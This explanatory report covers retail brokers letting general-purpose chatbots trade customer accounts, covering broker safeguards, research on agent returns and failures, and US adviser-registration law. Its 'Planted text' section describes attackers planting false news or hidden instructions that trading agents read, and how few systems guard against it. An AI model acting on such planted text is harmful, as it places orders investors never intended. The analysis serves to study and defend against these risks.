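# Regulating retail investors' delegation of trading decisions to general-purpose AI agents

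## How does an investor hand trading to a chatbot?

In agentic trading, an AI agent chooses or places orders in a customer's brokerage account. The agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as placing an order as well as produce text. It is often a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that its developer did not build or sell specifically to give investment advice. The customer writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the chatbot then reads the account, looks up prices and drafts or sends the order.

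In mid-2025 retail customers could hardly find a product that let a chatbot trade for them. Between January and June 2026, at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live customer accounts, according to a count by the trade publisher Finance Magnates (Chmiel, 2026, *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*). Nine of the ten named Claude as a model that customers could use. Most used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 and that lets chatbots use outside services. A broker that builds one MCP connection can accept whichever chatbot the customer prefers, which helps explain why so many launched within six months.

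### The parties

An investor who connects a chatbot to a brokerage account deals with two companies. The AI developer runs the model, and the broker holds the account and executes the orders. A broker (formally a broker-dealer) is a firm registered to trade securities for customers or for itself. The two companies need no relationship beyond the technical connection. Interactive Brokers' service page, *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, describes the AI platforms as unaffiliated third parties whose output the broker does not review.

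This arrangement does not formally involve an investment adviser. US law defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. Many also hold discretionary authority, the power to trade in someone else's account without asking before each trade. A chatbot that places orders unprompted has much the same power in practice.

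Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* classifies its agent accounts as self-directed, meaning that the customer decides and the broker carries out orders without recommending them. Yet Robinhood (2026) acknowledges in its launch notice that the product "operates differently from traditional self-directed investing", because an agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one. Both descriptions are accurate, but they are hard to reconcile, and much of the legal argument starts from that tension.

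Two bodies regulate the American firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that writes and enforces rules for the securities markets, including rules for brokers and advisers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes rules for its member brokers and examines them, under the SEC's oversight. Nearly all brokers that deal with the public must belong to it. Neither body has authority over a chatbot's developer unless the developer does something that makes it a broker or an adviser.

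### One order, from sentence to execution

Dana, a hypothetical customer, opens an account for an agent and puts $10,000 into it. She connects a general-purpose chatbot to the account and writes, "invest in AI but keep the risk moderate".

Dana first adds the broker's MCP address to the chatbot's settings, or picks the broker from a directory inside the chatbot. She then logs in on the broker's own page and authorises access. The AI developer does not receive her password. Through this connection, the chatbot can use only a fixed list of functions that the broker has chosen to offer. An early version of Robinhood's list, in *Trading with your agent*, had ten functions. Most only retrieved information: the customer's accounts, portfolio and buying power, open positions, past orders, live quotes, and whether a given share was open to trading. One simulated an order and returned warnings, one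 placed an order, and one cancelled an order. By contrast, Interactive Brokers warns that an agent operating the customer's logged-in web browser has full control of the account without any of these limits.

The chatbot alone turns Dana's sentence into a set of trades, because the broker's system has no field for "AI" or "moderate". The model decides which companies count as AI companies, how many to hold, and how much of the $10,000 to put in each. It can call the reading functions to check the available cash and share prices. It can also run the simulation, but may not unless told to. Each order it sends contains only a ticker symbol, a buy or sell instruction, a quantity, and an order type.

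When the broker receives that short message, it checks whether the connection has authority over the account, whether there is enough cash, whether the customer can trade the product, and whether the market is open. If the order passes, the broker sends it for execution and returns the result to the chatbot. Robinhood also sends a push notification to the customer's phone.

In approval mode, the customer confirms each order before the agent places it, while in autonomous mode the agent places orders without confirmation. Dana's agent is in autonomous mode, and it puts $6,000 of her $10,000 deposit into a single chip maker. The shares fall 40%, so she loses $2,400 on that holding, or 24% of her deposit.

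Nothing malfunctioned. The chip maker is plausibly an AI investment, the account had enough cash, and the order was valid. No check compared a 60% holding in one company with the word "moderate" in the investor's instruction, and the broker may not have seen that word at the time. It may be able to find the instruction afterwards. Robinhood said at launch that its support staff can "review exactly what you asked the agent to do" and compare that with what the agent did. This review is meant for disputes after the fact, but it means regulators cannot safely assume that a broker is unaware of the instruction.

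Approval mode would have let Dana see the $6,000 order and refuse it, but a customer may not recognise a bad order. In *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, a comparison for the review site StockBrokers.com, Inskip (2026) told Claude that she expected USO, an exchange-traded oil fund then at $127.66, to reach $140 within two weeks, and asked it to draft an options trade for her Interactive Brokers account. Claude proposed a bull call spread (buying one option and selling another with a higher strike price, which limits both the cost and the gain). It chose the later of two expiry dates, partly because that gave an extra week for the same cost. Inskip calculated that the extra week was actually a disadvantage, because if the fund hit $140 on 13 August, the later spread would be worth about $6.30 and the earlier one about $8.30. The draft then appeared in a separate tab at the broker, where she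 had seven days to reject it or review and submit it. Nothing was wrong with the form of the order, and Inskip caught the mistake in Claude's chat explanation because she knows how options are priced. A concentrated share purchase like Dana's is easier to spot, but a customer who has delegated the choice because she does not trust her own judgment may well approve it anyway.

### Three brokers' designs

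TradeStation had the first MCP server at a US broker, in January 2026. Robinhood followed on 27 May and Interactive Brokers connected Claude on 1 June. Since then all three have changed their terms, some of them substantially. By the brokers' own pages and Inskip's tests, this is how they stood in early November 2026:

| | Robinhood | Interactive Brokers | TradeStation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of orders | Off by default for outside chatbots; on by default for agents inside Robinhood's app | Customer submits every order, unless she qualifies for Autonomous Trading | Required for every order |
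| What the agent can read | Every Robinhood account the customer holds, with account numbers and order history | The one account that the customer authorises | Balances, positions, stock and option prices |
| What it can trade | Shares, single-leg options and crypto, only in the dedicated account | Autonomously: eligible stocks and equity options, only in the AI Partition | Whatever the customer's existing permissions allow, including options and futures |
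| Can it move money out? | No | No | No |
| How the customer stops it | Disconnects it in the app | Declines the draft, or revokes access in the Client Portal | Declines to confirm the order |
| Conditions of entry | An existing individual account in good standing; no minimum | For Autonomous Trading: ten approved trades first, and an individual account without margin | Any funded account, on request |

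Two Robinhood products have opposite default settings for approving trades. *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's current product page, advertises "approvals turned on by default" for Robinhood Agents, a built-in agent that runs on an outside developer's model. The company announced it on 29 September and is still rolling it out. For customers who connect their own Claude or ChatGPT, Inskip found that the approvals setting was off by default and not yet available to everyone. These customers can still tell the chatbot to ask before it trades, but the broker will accept the order whether or not it asks, so the safeguard depends entirely on the model following that instruction.

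Chatbot applications add their own permission prompts. TradeStation's *MCP Brings AI to Brokerage Accounts*, written in February, explains that Claude prompts the user the first time it needs each tool, and that the user can grant access once or always. A user who chooses "always" is not prompted for that tool again. This matters less at TradeStation than it might elsewhere, because the broker also requires confirmation of every order. Dana's loss could not have happened there unless she had approved the purchase.

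TradeStation also restricted access at first, admitting only customers with at least $10,000 in the account and a paid Claude subscription. By October it had dropped both requirements. The remaining safeguards are the confirmation and whatever trading permissions and risk controls the account already had. Inskip found no published caps on order size and no read-only setting.

Interactive Brokers at first let chatbots only draft trading instructions. Under this standard connection, the customer must open each instruction on one of the broker's own platforms and submit it before it reaches the market. On 21 October the company added Autonomous Trading, which works inside an "AI Partition", a compartment beneath the customer's main account. The customer funds it with cash from the main account, up to limits the broker sets, and cannot move existing holdings into it. The agent may use four simple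 order types that lapse at the end of the day. It may not borrow, sell short, or buy fractional shares or penny stocks. Joint, retirement and adviser-managed accounts do not qualify. The broker lists the service as planned for eligible clients of its American, Australian, Singaporean and British companies, so a given customer may not have it yet.

To qualify, the customer must carry out at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks in approval mode. This ensures that she has seen and approved several of the agent's drafts. But it is a weak trial of the agent, because the trades can total as little as $1,000, two weeks is a short time to judge any investment strategy, and she can give the agent a different task afterwards. The company plans to offer an eligibility test as an alternative.

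Both the partition and Robinhood's dedicated account limit losses by limiting the deposit. This protects the rest of an investor's savings, so Dana cannot lose her retirement fund this way, but it doesn't control how the agent divides the money inside the account. The deposit also caps losses only if the agent cannot borrow, which Interactive Brokers prohibits. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the pre-release terms for employees testing the in-app agent, covers agent accounts opened on margin, where losses can exceed the deposit. These are not the customer terms, but they show that a separate account does not by itself cap losses.

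Stopping an agent does not cancel its outstanding orders or sell the shares it has bought. At Interactive Brokers, a customer who revokes an agent's access has to cancel any pending or partly filled orders herself. Under Robinhood's terms for employee testers, pausing the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel an order that Robinhood has already received. The same terms describe automations that can run as often as every minute. If Dana disconnects the agent when the chip maker is down 10%, she still owns the shares.

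Chmiel reports that none of the ten launches in the Finance Magnates count let an agent deposit, withdraw or transfer client funds, and Inskip included only products with the same restriction in her comparison. However, Robinhood runs a second MCP connection, for banking, that lets an agent spend on a virtual credit card up to a limit the customer sets. Public, another US broker, discloses that its own built-in agents can transfer money.

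Other brokers have tried controls that these three lack. Webull lets customers cap the size of an order, restrict the agent to a list of named shares, or make the agent read-only. On 29 September it began holding every order sent through its hosted server until the customer confirms it, but software on the customer's own machine can still trade directly. Its local server caps each order at $10,000 by default. tastytrade requires the agent to preview each order and obtain a token that is valid for 60 seconds and only for that exact order, so an agent cannot preview an order for one share and then buy a thousand. tastytrade notes that the token does not prove a person agreed, because the agent can request and redeem it unaided. Public's agents need approval once, for the strategy, and then run without further approval.

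A $6,000 purchase is below Webull's default cap and tastytrade's default cap of $50,000, and it would be ordinary in a large enough AI Partition. A customer who set her own cap at $1,000 would have made the agent build the position through several smaller purchases, and she might have noticed. But none of the controls that Inskip describes measures how concentrated a portfolio is or compares it with what the customer said she wanted. The brokers limit access, size and product, but leave the chatbot and the customer to make sure that trades fit the customer's wishes.

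### How many people use it

Of the 14 brokers that Inskip reviews, seven ran their own MCP servers on 2 November 2026, all launched that year. Charles Schwab and E*TRADE had none, although outside programmers have built unofficial ones on top of their systems. Fidelity, Merrill Edge, Ally Invest and Firstrade offered no public interface that a chatbot could use. eToro has agent products but does not sell them to Americans.

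Robinhood has published the most about take-up. In its second-quarter results, it reported nearly 100,000 customers with agentic accounts, holding over $100 million in total. By the autumn, it was reporting about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of notional trading volume, according to the comparison site Finder. Most recently, chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the 27 October earnings call that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

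The $1.6 billion is the value of everything the accounts bought and sold, so $1,000 that goes into a share and out again counts as $2,000. It works out to about $8,000 for each of the 200,000 accounts. Balances are far smaller, averaging roughly $1,250 on the October figure, or somewhat more per funded account if many are empty. Volume of more than six times the balance within about four months of launch points to fairly brisk trading, though a few very active accounts could have produced most of it. By coincidence, Robinhood's automated portfolio service had also attracted $1.6 billion by late April, from more than 285,000 customers, The Information reported, but that figure is money held in accounts, not trading volume.

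This is still a small business, and Dana's $10,000 makes her a large customer. The agentic accounts hold well under 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform, and 200,000 people are less than 1% of its funded customers. The first users were also unusual. A Robinhood product executive told Fortune (2026) that the first version was for early adopters who would bring their own tools, and setting it up could mean typing a command into a terminal. The in-app agent takes a few taps on a phone to set up. Tenev said usage growth was accelerating. Schwab is preparing MCP servers too, its chief executive said in October, so that clients can use a chatbot for research and to look up their balances, though not to move money.

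## How well do AI agents advise and trade, and how do they fail?

Robinhood publishes how many customers use agents and how much they trade, but these figures don't measure how well the agents perform. The evidence on performance comes mostly from researchers. Some have asked models to recommend a portfolio, as an adviser would, and others have given models an account and watched them trade. Dana's agent did both jobs when it decided what a moderate AI portfolio should contain and then bought one.

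### Advice that follows a single fact

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, examined how much of a client's situation a model uses. They looked for what they call heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should weigh many facts about a person depends on only one or two. This is hard to spot in any one answer because a model can mention a client's age, debts and children in its explanation and still pick the portfolio it would have picked without those facts.

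Ross and Lo made up 1,000 clients, varying ten characteristics almost independently, including age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline and self-reported tolerance for risk. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano) divided each client's money among 20 products, such as savings accounts, Treasury bonds, share funds and cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo then fitted a separate statistical model to predict the allocations from the clients' characteristics, and calculated each characteristic's share s of the statistical model's predictive weight. Their measure of collapse is the sum of the squared shares, s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ². It equals 1 if one characteristic carries all the weight and 1/k if all k carry equal weight.

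GPT-4o scored 0.78 on the decision of how much to put into shares, with risk tolerance carrying 88% of the weight. The fitted model describes GPT-4o's choices well, accounting for 88% of their variation. GPT-5.4 drew on more of the profile, but risk tolerance still carried 55% of the weight for shares and 52% for bonds. Requiring the models to search the web first did not end this reliance. The weight on risk tolerance for shares fell from 55% to 51% with GPT-5.4 and rose from 54% to 63% with GPT-5.4 Mini. OpenAI has since released successors to all four models, so these percentages may not hold for the chatbot a customer connects today.

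The finding matters for suitability, the requirement that advice fit the client's finances, aims and tolerance for risk. The client must be both willing to take an investment's risk and able to afford the losses. Two people may both call themselves moderate when one is 30 with a salary and savings and the other is 68, in debt and about to need the cash. Ross and Lo's models responded mainly to willingness to take risk and much less to ability to afford losses. Dana's instruction included one word about risk and nothing about her income or when she needs the money. Her chatbot would have done better to ask for those facts, but the study gives reason to doubt that her answers would have changed the portfolio much.

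Fieberg and colleagues, whom Ross and Lo cite, viewed the same pattern more favorably. They tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and thought it broadly appropriate that the models followed stated risk tolerance, because risk tolerance is central to portfolio theory. Ross and Lo reply that people report it badly, overstating their tolerance when markets have been rising. Ross and Lo held the models to a legal standard and did not test human advisers on the same 1,000 profiles. Human advisers may not do well either. In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that among Canadian households, who a client's adviser was explained more of the variation in portfolio risk than the client's own attributes did.

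The models diversified reasonably well. Their average portfolios scored between 0.17 and 0.20 on a concentration scale that runs from 0.05 for an even split across the 20 products to 1 for everything in one product. Dana's 60% holding alone would bring her score to at least 0.36. But the products were funds and broad categories, so the study does not test how a model behaves when it can pick individual companies, as Dana's could.

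### Returns against an index

Researchers began testing agents in live markets in 2025. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested four agent designs (the memory, prompts and division of labour around a model) on five models each, with one decision a day. The AI lab Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money using price data and the same prompt. Its report is *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger record, of customers' agents on two crypto platforms that the researchers' own laboratory built. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is the most careful test of share trading. It replayed three periods of American market history and showed the agents each headline only after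 the minute it was published.

| Test | Models | Market and period | Compared with | Trading costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Two shares and two cryptocurrencies, August–September 2025 | Holding the same asset | Not deducted | Tesla: best agent +40.8%, holding +46.9% |
| Alpha Arena | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen3 Max | Crypto derivatives, just over two weeks to 3 November 2025 | One another | Included, as trades were real | Four of six lost money |
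| Barton and colleagues, first platform | Qwen3-235B | 12 memecoins, 21 days, February–March 2026 | No index | Included, 2.3% a trade | Median account kept 49% of its value; 16% made a profit |
| Wang | Six small and mid-size models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56 large US shares, January–November 2026, and all of 2020 and 2022 | S&P 500 fund | Deducted | 2026: −0.6% to +8.1% by model, fund +12.1% |

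The 2025 tests were short, and developers have since replaced all the models tested. The tests' main conclusions also go further than their results support. Qian and colleagues concluded that agents can trade profitably and often beat holding the asset. On Tesla, however, none of their combinations of agent and model beat holding the shares, and one agent running on GPT-4.1 lost 38.7% over two months in which the share price rose by nearly half. Several agents did make money on BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell 6.9%. The return formula counts only price changes, so it leaves out trading costs, even for an agent that traded every day.

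In Alpha Arena, the models traded perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and allow heavy borrowing. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489 and GPT-5 with $4,126. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts ChatGPT's loss at 63%, a little more than that balance implies. Together the six models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. The order of finish is not a reliable ranking of the models, because Nof1 found that small changes to the prompt changed how they traded.

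Wang measured that kind of luck. When he ran the same model twice over the same period, changing only the random seed, the results differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A contest that runs each model once is therefore weak evidence of which is better, so Wang ran 91 tests.

Wang then tested how much of the returns came from stock-picking. Anyone who holds shares in a rising market makes money, so he subtracted what each portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares. The remainder, called alpha, is the part that stock-picking could explain. He could not distinguish alpha from zero in any run. A single year is too short to detect anything but very large skill, so the average over all runs is better evidence. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year across them, and the 95% interval only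 just included zero, running from −4.7% up to +0.1%. When he replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day, the random choices did about as well.

The agents trailed the index in 2026 largely because they kept much of their money in cash, with 57% in shares on an average day. Holding cash helped them in 2022, when the index fund lost 18.6% and the worst model lost an average of 8.4%. All six models learned from text written after 2022, and Wang showed that GPT-5.6 Luna could partly recall how individual shares moved that year. He hid company names and dates in half of each model's planned runs to limit this, but any remaining memory should have made the 2022 results look better.

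Other long tests had similar results. When FINSABER tested more than 100 stocks over 20 years, most of the advantage reported in earlier studies disappeared, according to the survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). In the benchmark *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which uses Chinese shares, GPT-5.5 had a median return of −0.15% over ten test periods, or −1.43% when company identities were hidden.

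In contrast, *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its practice account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, against 14.4% for the S&P 500 fund, though with a larger fall along the way. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, within a system that buys shares whose prices have been rising, so the gain is poor evidence for the models' judgment. This is consistent with Wang's finding that a mechanical trend-following rule made 19.0% in 2026, more than any model averaged.

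Wang did not test the largest models now on sale. They may do better, but there is some reason to doubt it. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test, models that scored high on a general chatbot ranking did not necessarily trade better. Barton and colleagues gave several frontier models 416 situations from their own platforms and found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

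### Misread instructions

An agent can place a valid order that the customer didn't mean, as Dana's did. Barton and colleagues saw this across a whole platform, where customers set the agent's trading frequency on a slider from 1 to 5 and also described a strategy in their own words. When the two conflicted, agents on this second platform often followed the written strategy and traded far more than the slider setting allowed. On the first platform, which had the same sliders, agents followed the slider. Customers had no way to predict which instruction an agent would follow.

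Precise instructions seem to help. On the first platform, owners who gave concrete, numerical instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as the typical owner. They may have been better traders to begin with, but precise instructions are easy to give. "No more than 10% in any one company" would have left Dana's agent much less discretion than "moderate" did.

A bigger mistake happened on 22 February 2026. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, a crypto bot that an OpenAI employee had set up days earlier with $50,000 and told to "make no mistakes". The bot was trying to send a small tip to a stranger on X but sent its entire holdings. The usual figure of $250,000 is the bot's own estimate, and Finder offers no independent valuation. The error was a crypto transfer and involved no securities, trade or brokerage account. Dana's agent could not have repeated it,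 because it has no power to move money out of the account. It could still order the wrong quantity, up to whatever the account can pay for.

### Stale and invented data

A model learns about companies and the economy from text that ends at a cutoff date, and it may get that date wrong. Ren and colleagues describe a test of 2026 models whose knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their vendors stated. In another study they review, models on a typical day treated unreleased economic figures as if they already had them. An agent that makes this mistake may trade on a number that doesn't exist.

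Connecting the model to live data helps only if the data are fresh and the model uses them. Qian and colleagues asked two people to check 40 of the daily news summaries that fed their agents. Seven had date problems, mainly because a current link led to an article that was a day or two old. In Ross and Lo's experiment, a model with access to web search never used it without encouragement, and used it for only 0.7% of clients with encouragement. Dana's agent can fetch a live share price from her broker, but the price won't show that a company lost its biggest customer last month.

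### Planted text

Agents read news, social media posts and web pages, so someone who wants to influence an agent's trades can plant a false story or a hidden instruction in a source it is likely to read. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues summarise, researchers altered headlines on a single day, and the trading system's annual return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 at worst. In another, 69% of invented news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

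Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined the defences of 26 systems that let AI agents analyse or trade options, including eight interfaces that brokers and exchanges supply. None of the 26 verified who had written the text it relied on or checked its market data against another source. Of the 22 that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model, where text planted by an attacker cannot influence it. Most of those limits restrict order size, so a manipulated order of ordinary size would still pass. Human approval can also miss manipulation, because the customer sees the order but not the text that led to it.

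### Excessive risk and turnover

Options make the consequences of one bad order much larger. Suppose an agent sells a put option, which obliges the account to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the other party chooses, and buys another put at $95 as protection. If it collects $100 for the pair, the most the account can lose is $400. If the agent leaves out the protective put and still collects $100, the possible loss is $9,900. The possible loss on a call option sold without cover is unlimited, because a share price has no ceiling.

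Wang and Saxena found that 13 of the 26 systems, including six of the eight broker interfaces, could incur an unlimited loss, and that 17 could trade without a mandatory human step. Only four of the 22 that could place orders calculated the maximum loss and enforced a limit on it beforehand. Robinhood and Alpaca, another broker, bar uncovered options, so losses there can be large but not unlimited. These scores reflect what the documented designs permit and do not measure how often customers lose money that way. Some are out of date. Wang and Saxena recorded no confirmation step at Webull, whose hosted server now has one.

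On the second of Barton and colleagues' platforms, agents could choose how much risk to take, and most accounts traded practice money at live prices. The typical agent borrowed to hold positions worth five times its stake in both the calmest markets and the wildest, which were nearly six times as volatile. Forced closures ended only 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Asking the model to calculate beforehand how far the price could move before a forced closure did not change how much it bet. A ban on borrowing, like the one in Interactive Brokers' AI Partition, prevents this failure.

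Excessive trading also reduces returns, though less visibly. *MemTrial* (2026) compares model-run portfolios with equal weighting, the simple policy of holding every asset in equal amounts. On one of its two test sets, the two earned about the same before costs. But the models' portfolios changed substantially every day and incurred trading costs of 0.010% to 0.025% a day, or roughly 2.5% to 6.3% a year. Trading costs under equal weighting were about a tenth of the lower figure.

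### The case for agents

People who trade for themselves also do badly, and an agent should be compared with them if its customer would otherwise pick her own shares. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The 20% that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9%. Commissions were much higher then, but the finding still suggests that an agent could help an impatient investor simply by trading less than she would. The brisk trading in Robinhood's agentic accounts suggests that agents may not do so.

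Barton and colleagues made the most direct comparison between agents and people. Over four days in August 2026, 41% of the trades that agents completed made money, compared with 50% for retail traders on the exchange that supplied the platform's prices. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of the human traders' accounts. These periods are very short, the market is leveraged crypto, and the human traders came from a leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders. But the agents' simulated accounts paid no funding charges and always got the quoted price, which made their results look better.

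Cost and access are better arguments. An adviser who charged 1% a year would earn $100 from Dana's $10,000, and many firms would not take her on for that. A chatbot will answer her questions at any hour, and Ross and Lo cite a study in which AI advisers matched human ones at finding out what clients wanted. The saving depends on her already having the chatbot, because a $20 monthly subscription would cost $240 a year, or 2.4% of her account and 19% of the average Robinhood agentic account. Robo-advisers, which manage investments mainly by software, already offer cheap diversified portfolios to people like her, and none of the trading tests above compared the agents with one.

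Supporters also hope that an agent will keep to a plan when its owner would panic. Federal Reserve experiments described by Ren and colleagues give this some support, because AI agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied more on their own information. But in Wang's replay of the 2020 crash, agents left to their own judgment behaved much like frightened people. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at the low on 23 March, and were back to only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

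The agents were much better at following a rule. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash whenever markets looked uncertain or risky, its holding of shares fell by about 30 percentage points in all six paired tests, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. This covers only one rule and one model, but it suggests that agents can maintain a fixed mix of index funds, rebalanced every quarter, whereas Dana asked hers to choose the companies.

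## Must the company behind the chatbot register as an adviser or a broker?

Dana's chatbot chose which stocks to buy and how much of each, and then bought them. A person who did that for pay would normally have to register as an investment adviser. It is an open question whether OpenAI or Anthropic must register because its model did so. After Robinhood's launch, lawyers at Husch Blackwell wrote on LexBlog that the SEC might answer it case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation to follow.

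Anyone who works as an adviser without registering risks an injunction and possibly criminal penalties. Advisers also owe their clients a fiduciary duty, so a developer that counted as an adviser would have to act in its users' interest, which software companies normally don't have to do. Andrew Lo of MIT told CNBC that AI has the financial knowledge to replace human advisers but no legal obligation to act in the user's interest, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*.

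The argument that the developer is an adviser is fairly strong, though untested. The argument that it is a broker is weaker, mainly because of how the developer charges.

### The three elements of the adviser definition

Section 202(a)(11) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who, "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about the value of securities or about whether to buy or sell them. It also covers people who regularly issue reports on securities for pay. In 1987 the SEC's staff, writing with the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, explained how they read this definition in *Applicability of the Investment Advisers Act to Financial Planners, Pension Consultants* (Release IA-1092). The release is relevant to general-purpose chatbots despite its age because it deals with people who mix investment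 advice with other services, such as financial planners and the agents of athletes and entertainers.

Compensation is the easiest element to meet. The staff count any economic benefit, including a single fee for a bundle of services with no separate charge for advice. On the staff's reading, a $20 chatbot subscription is compensation for picking shares even though it also buys help with recipes and spreadsheets. Free plans are harder to classify. Their developers may still benefit from the conversations. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, allows the company to train its models on users' chats unless they opt out. Whether that is an economic benefit in the staff's sense is untested.

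The staff consider a person to be "in the business" of giving advice if any one of these is true:

- He presents himself to the public as an investment adviser or as someone who provides investment advice.
- He receives a clearly definable charge for the advice, or a payment when the client acts on it.
- He gives specific investment advice on anything other than "rare, isolated and non-periodic instances".

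A developer that disclaims being an adviser and charges a flat subscription can probably avoid the first two, but specific advice is a problem. The staff count advice as specific if it recommends particular securities, categories such as medical technology stocks, or percentages to put into different types of fund. They exclude only very general advice, such as dividing one's assets among securities, life insurance and tangible property. Putting 60% of Dana's money into one chip maker is clearly specific.

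According to the release, advice need not be a person's principal activity or any particular portion of the business, so the developer could be an adviser even if share-picking is a tiny part of what its chatbot does. A sports agent who mostly negotiates contracts can be an adviser if he also invests his clients' money. How often a person gives advice matters but isn't decisive, and agentic accounts are already common enough that the leading chatbots are unlikely to pick shares only rarely.

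Dana's chatbot also meets the third element, because company shares are securities. Terms.Law, a legal guide for businesses, notes that futures, some commodities and crypto that is not a security may fall under other regimes instead. It places a paid AI trading coach that discusses securities "squarely inside the elements" of the adviser definition, but such a coach, unlike a general-purpose chatbot, is sold for that purpose.

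The wording of the statute is settled law, but IA-1092 is only the SEC staff's opinion of what it means, issued 47 years after Congress passed the Act. A court might follow that opinion because it is detailed and long-standing, or might interpret the Act for itself. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to defer to an SEC interpretation of the same section, partly because the agency had written it 37 years after the Act was passed.

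### Whose advice is it?

The definition applies to a "person", which in law includes a company but not software. If the chatbot's output is investment advice, some person has to be giving it. The Husch Blackwell lawyers say that person could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it, or a firm that licenses it to users. Dana connected her own chatbot, so the only companies involved are the developer and the broker. Robinhood, in its disclosures, treats an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own.

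The developer's best argument is that it sells a general tool and the customer turns it into an investment service. No employee picked the chip maker or knew that Dana was investing. A company that makes spreadsheets does not become an adviser when a customer builds a portfolio in one. But a spreadsheet applies formulas the customer chose, whereas Dana wrote one sentence and the model chose the companies and the amounts. Automation is not a defence by itself either, since robo-advisers register even though software selects their portfolios. Robo-advisers, however, build and sell their software to manage investments. Neither the Act nor IA-1092 settles how much a product's purpose matters when it can do almost anything.

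According to the law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), whether a chatbot's developer must register as an adviser or a broker depends on the tool's features. If so, the developer's case for not registering weakens as it adds features for investors. A developer that lists brokers in the chatbot's own directory, shows customers their portfolios or advertises help with investing comes closer to presenting itself as a source of investment advice than one whose chatbot only answers questions about shares.

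State regulators could also bring a case, even if the developer persuaded the SEC not to. IA-1092 counted about 40 states that regulated advisers, typically under laws much like the federal one.

### Does a chatbot count as a publisher?

The Act excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication of "general and regular circulation". The leading case on that exclusion is *Lowe v. SEC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. The SEC had barred Lowe from associating with an investment adviser, and when he published newsletters about securities anyway, the agency sued to stop him. Five justices held that his newsletters fell within the exclusion, so he was not an adviser.

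The majority took "bona fide" to mean genuine, with disinterested commentary rather than promotion. It read "general and regular" as excluding tipsters who send occasional bulletins in response to market events. It thought both conditions reflected a distinction between publishing and personal service. Congress had aimed the Act at people who provide "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", and a newsletter did not become personal merely by discussing specific shares. Lowe sent all his subscribers the same text, regardless of their portfolios.

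A chatbot developer can plausibly argue that it resembles Lowe, because it offers the same model to the public and may have no stake in which shares users buy. The majority read the exclusion broadly because Congress had not wanted to license the press. The other three justices who took part thought Lowe was an adviser under the Act, but that the First Amendment barred the SEC from imposing a total ban on his publishing. A developer that did not qualify for the exclusion could therefore still raise a constitutional objection.

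An older SEC test would have helped the developer more. In 1977 the agency limited the exclusion to publications that were not primarily a vehicle for distributing investment advice, and Interactive Brokers still uses similar wording in its guide to the exclusion. A general-purpose chatbot would probably pass that test, because investment advice is a small part of its use. But the *Lowe* majority found that the test missed the main point of the legislative history, which was whether the advice was personal.

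On that point Dana's chatbot looks much less like a newsletter. It read her account, interpreted her instruction and produced an answer for her alone, and she could ask follow-up questions about her own holdings. "Circulation" also poorly describes text that one person sees. An agent that trades on breaking news resembles the tipster whose bulletins follow the market more than a magazine with a regular schedule. National Law Review's *Navigating the Publisher’s Exclusion Under the Advisers Act* (2025) warns that even professionals who publish ordinary analysis online may overlook how fine the line is between publishing and advising.

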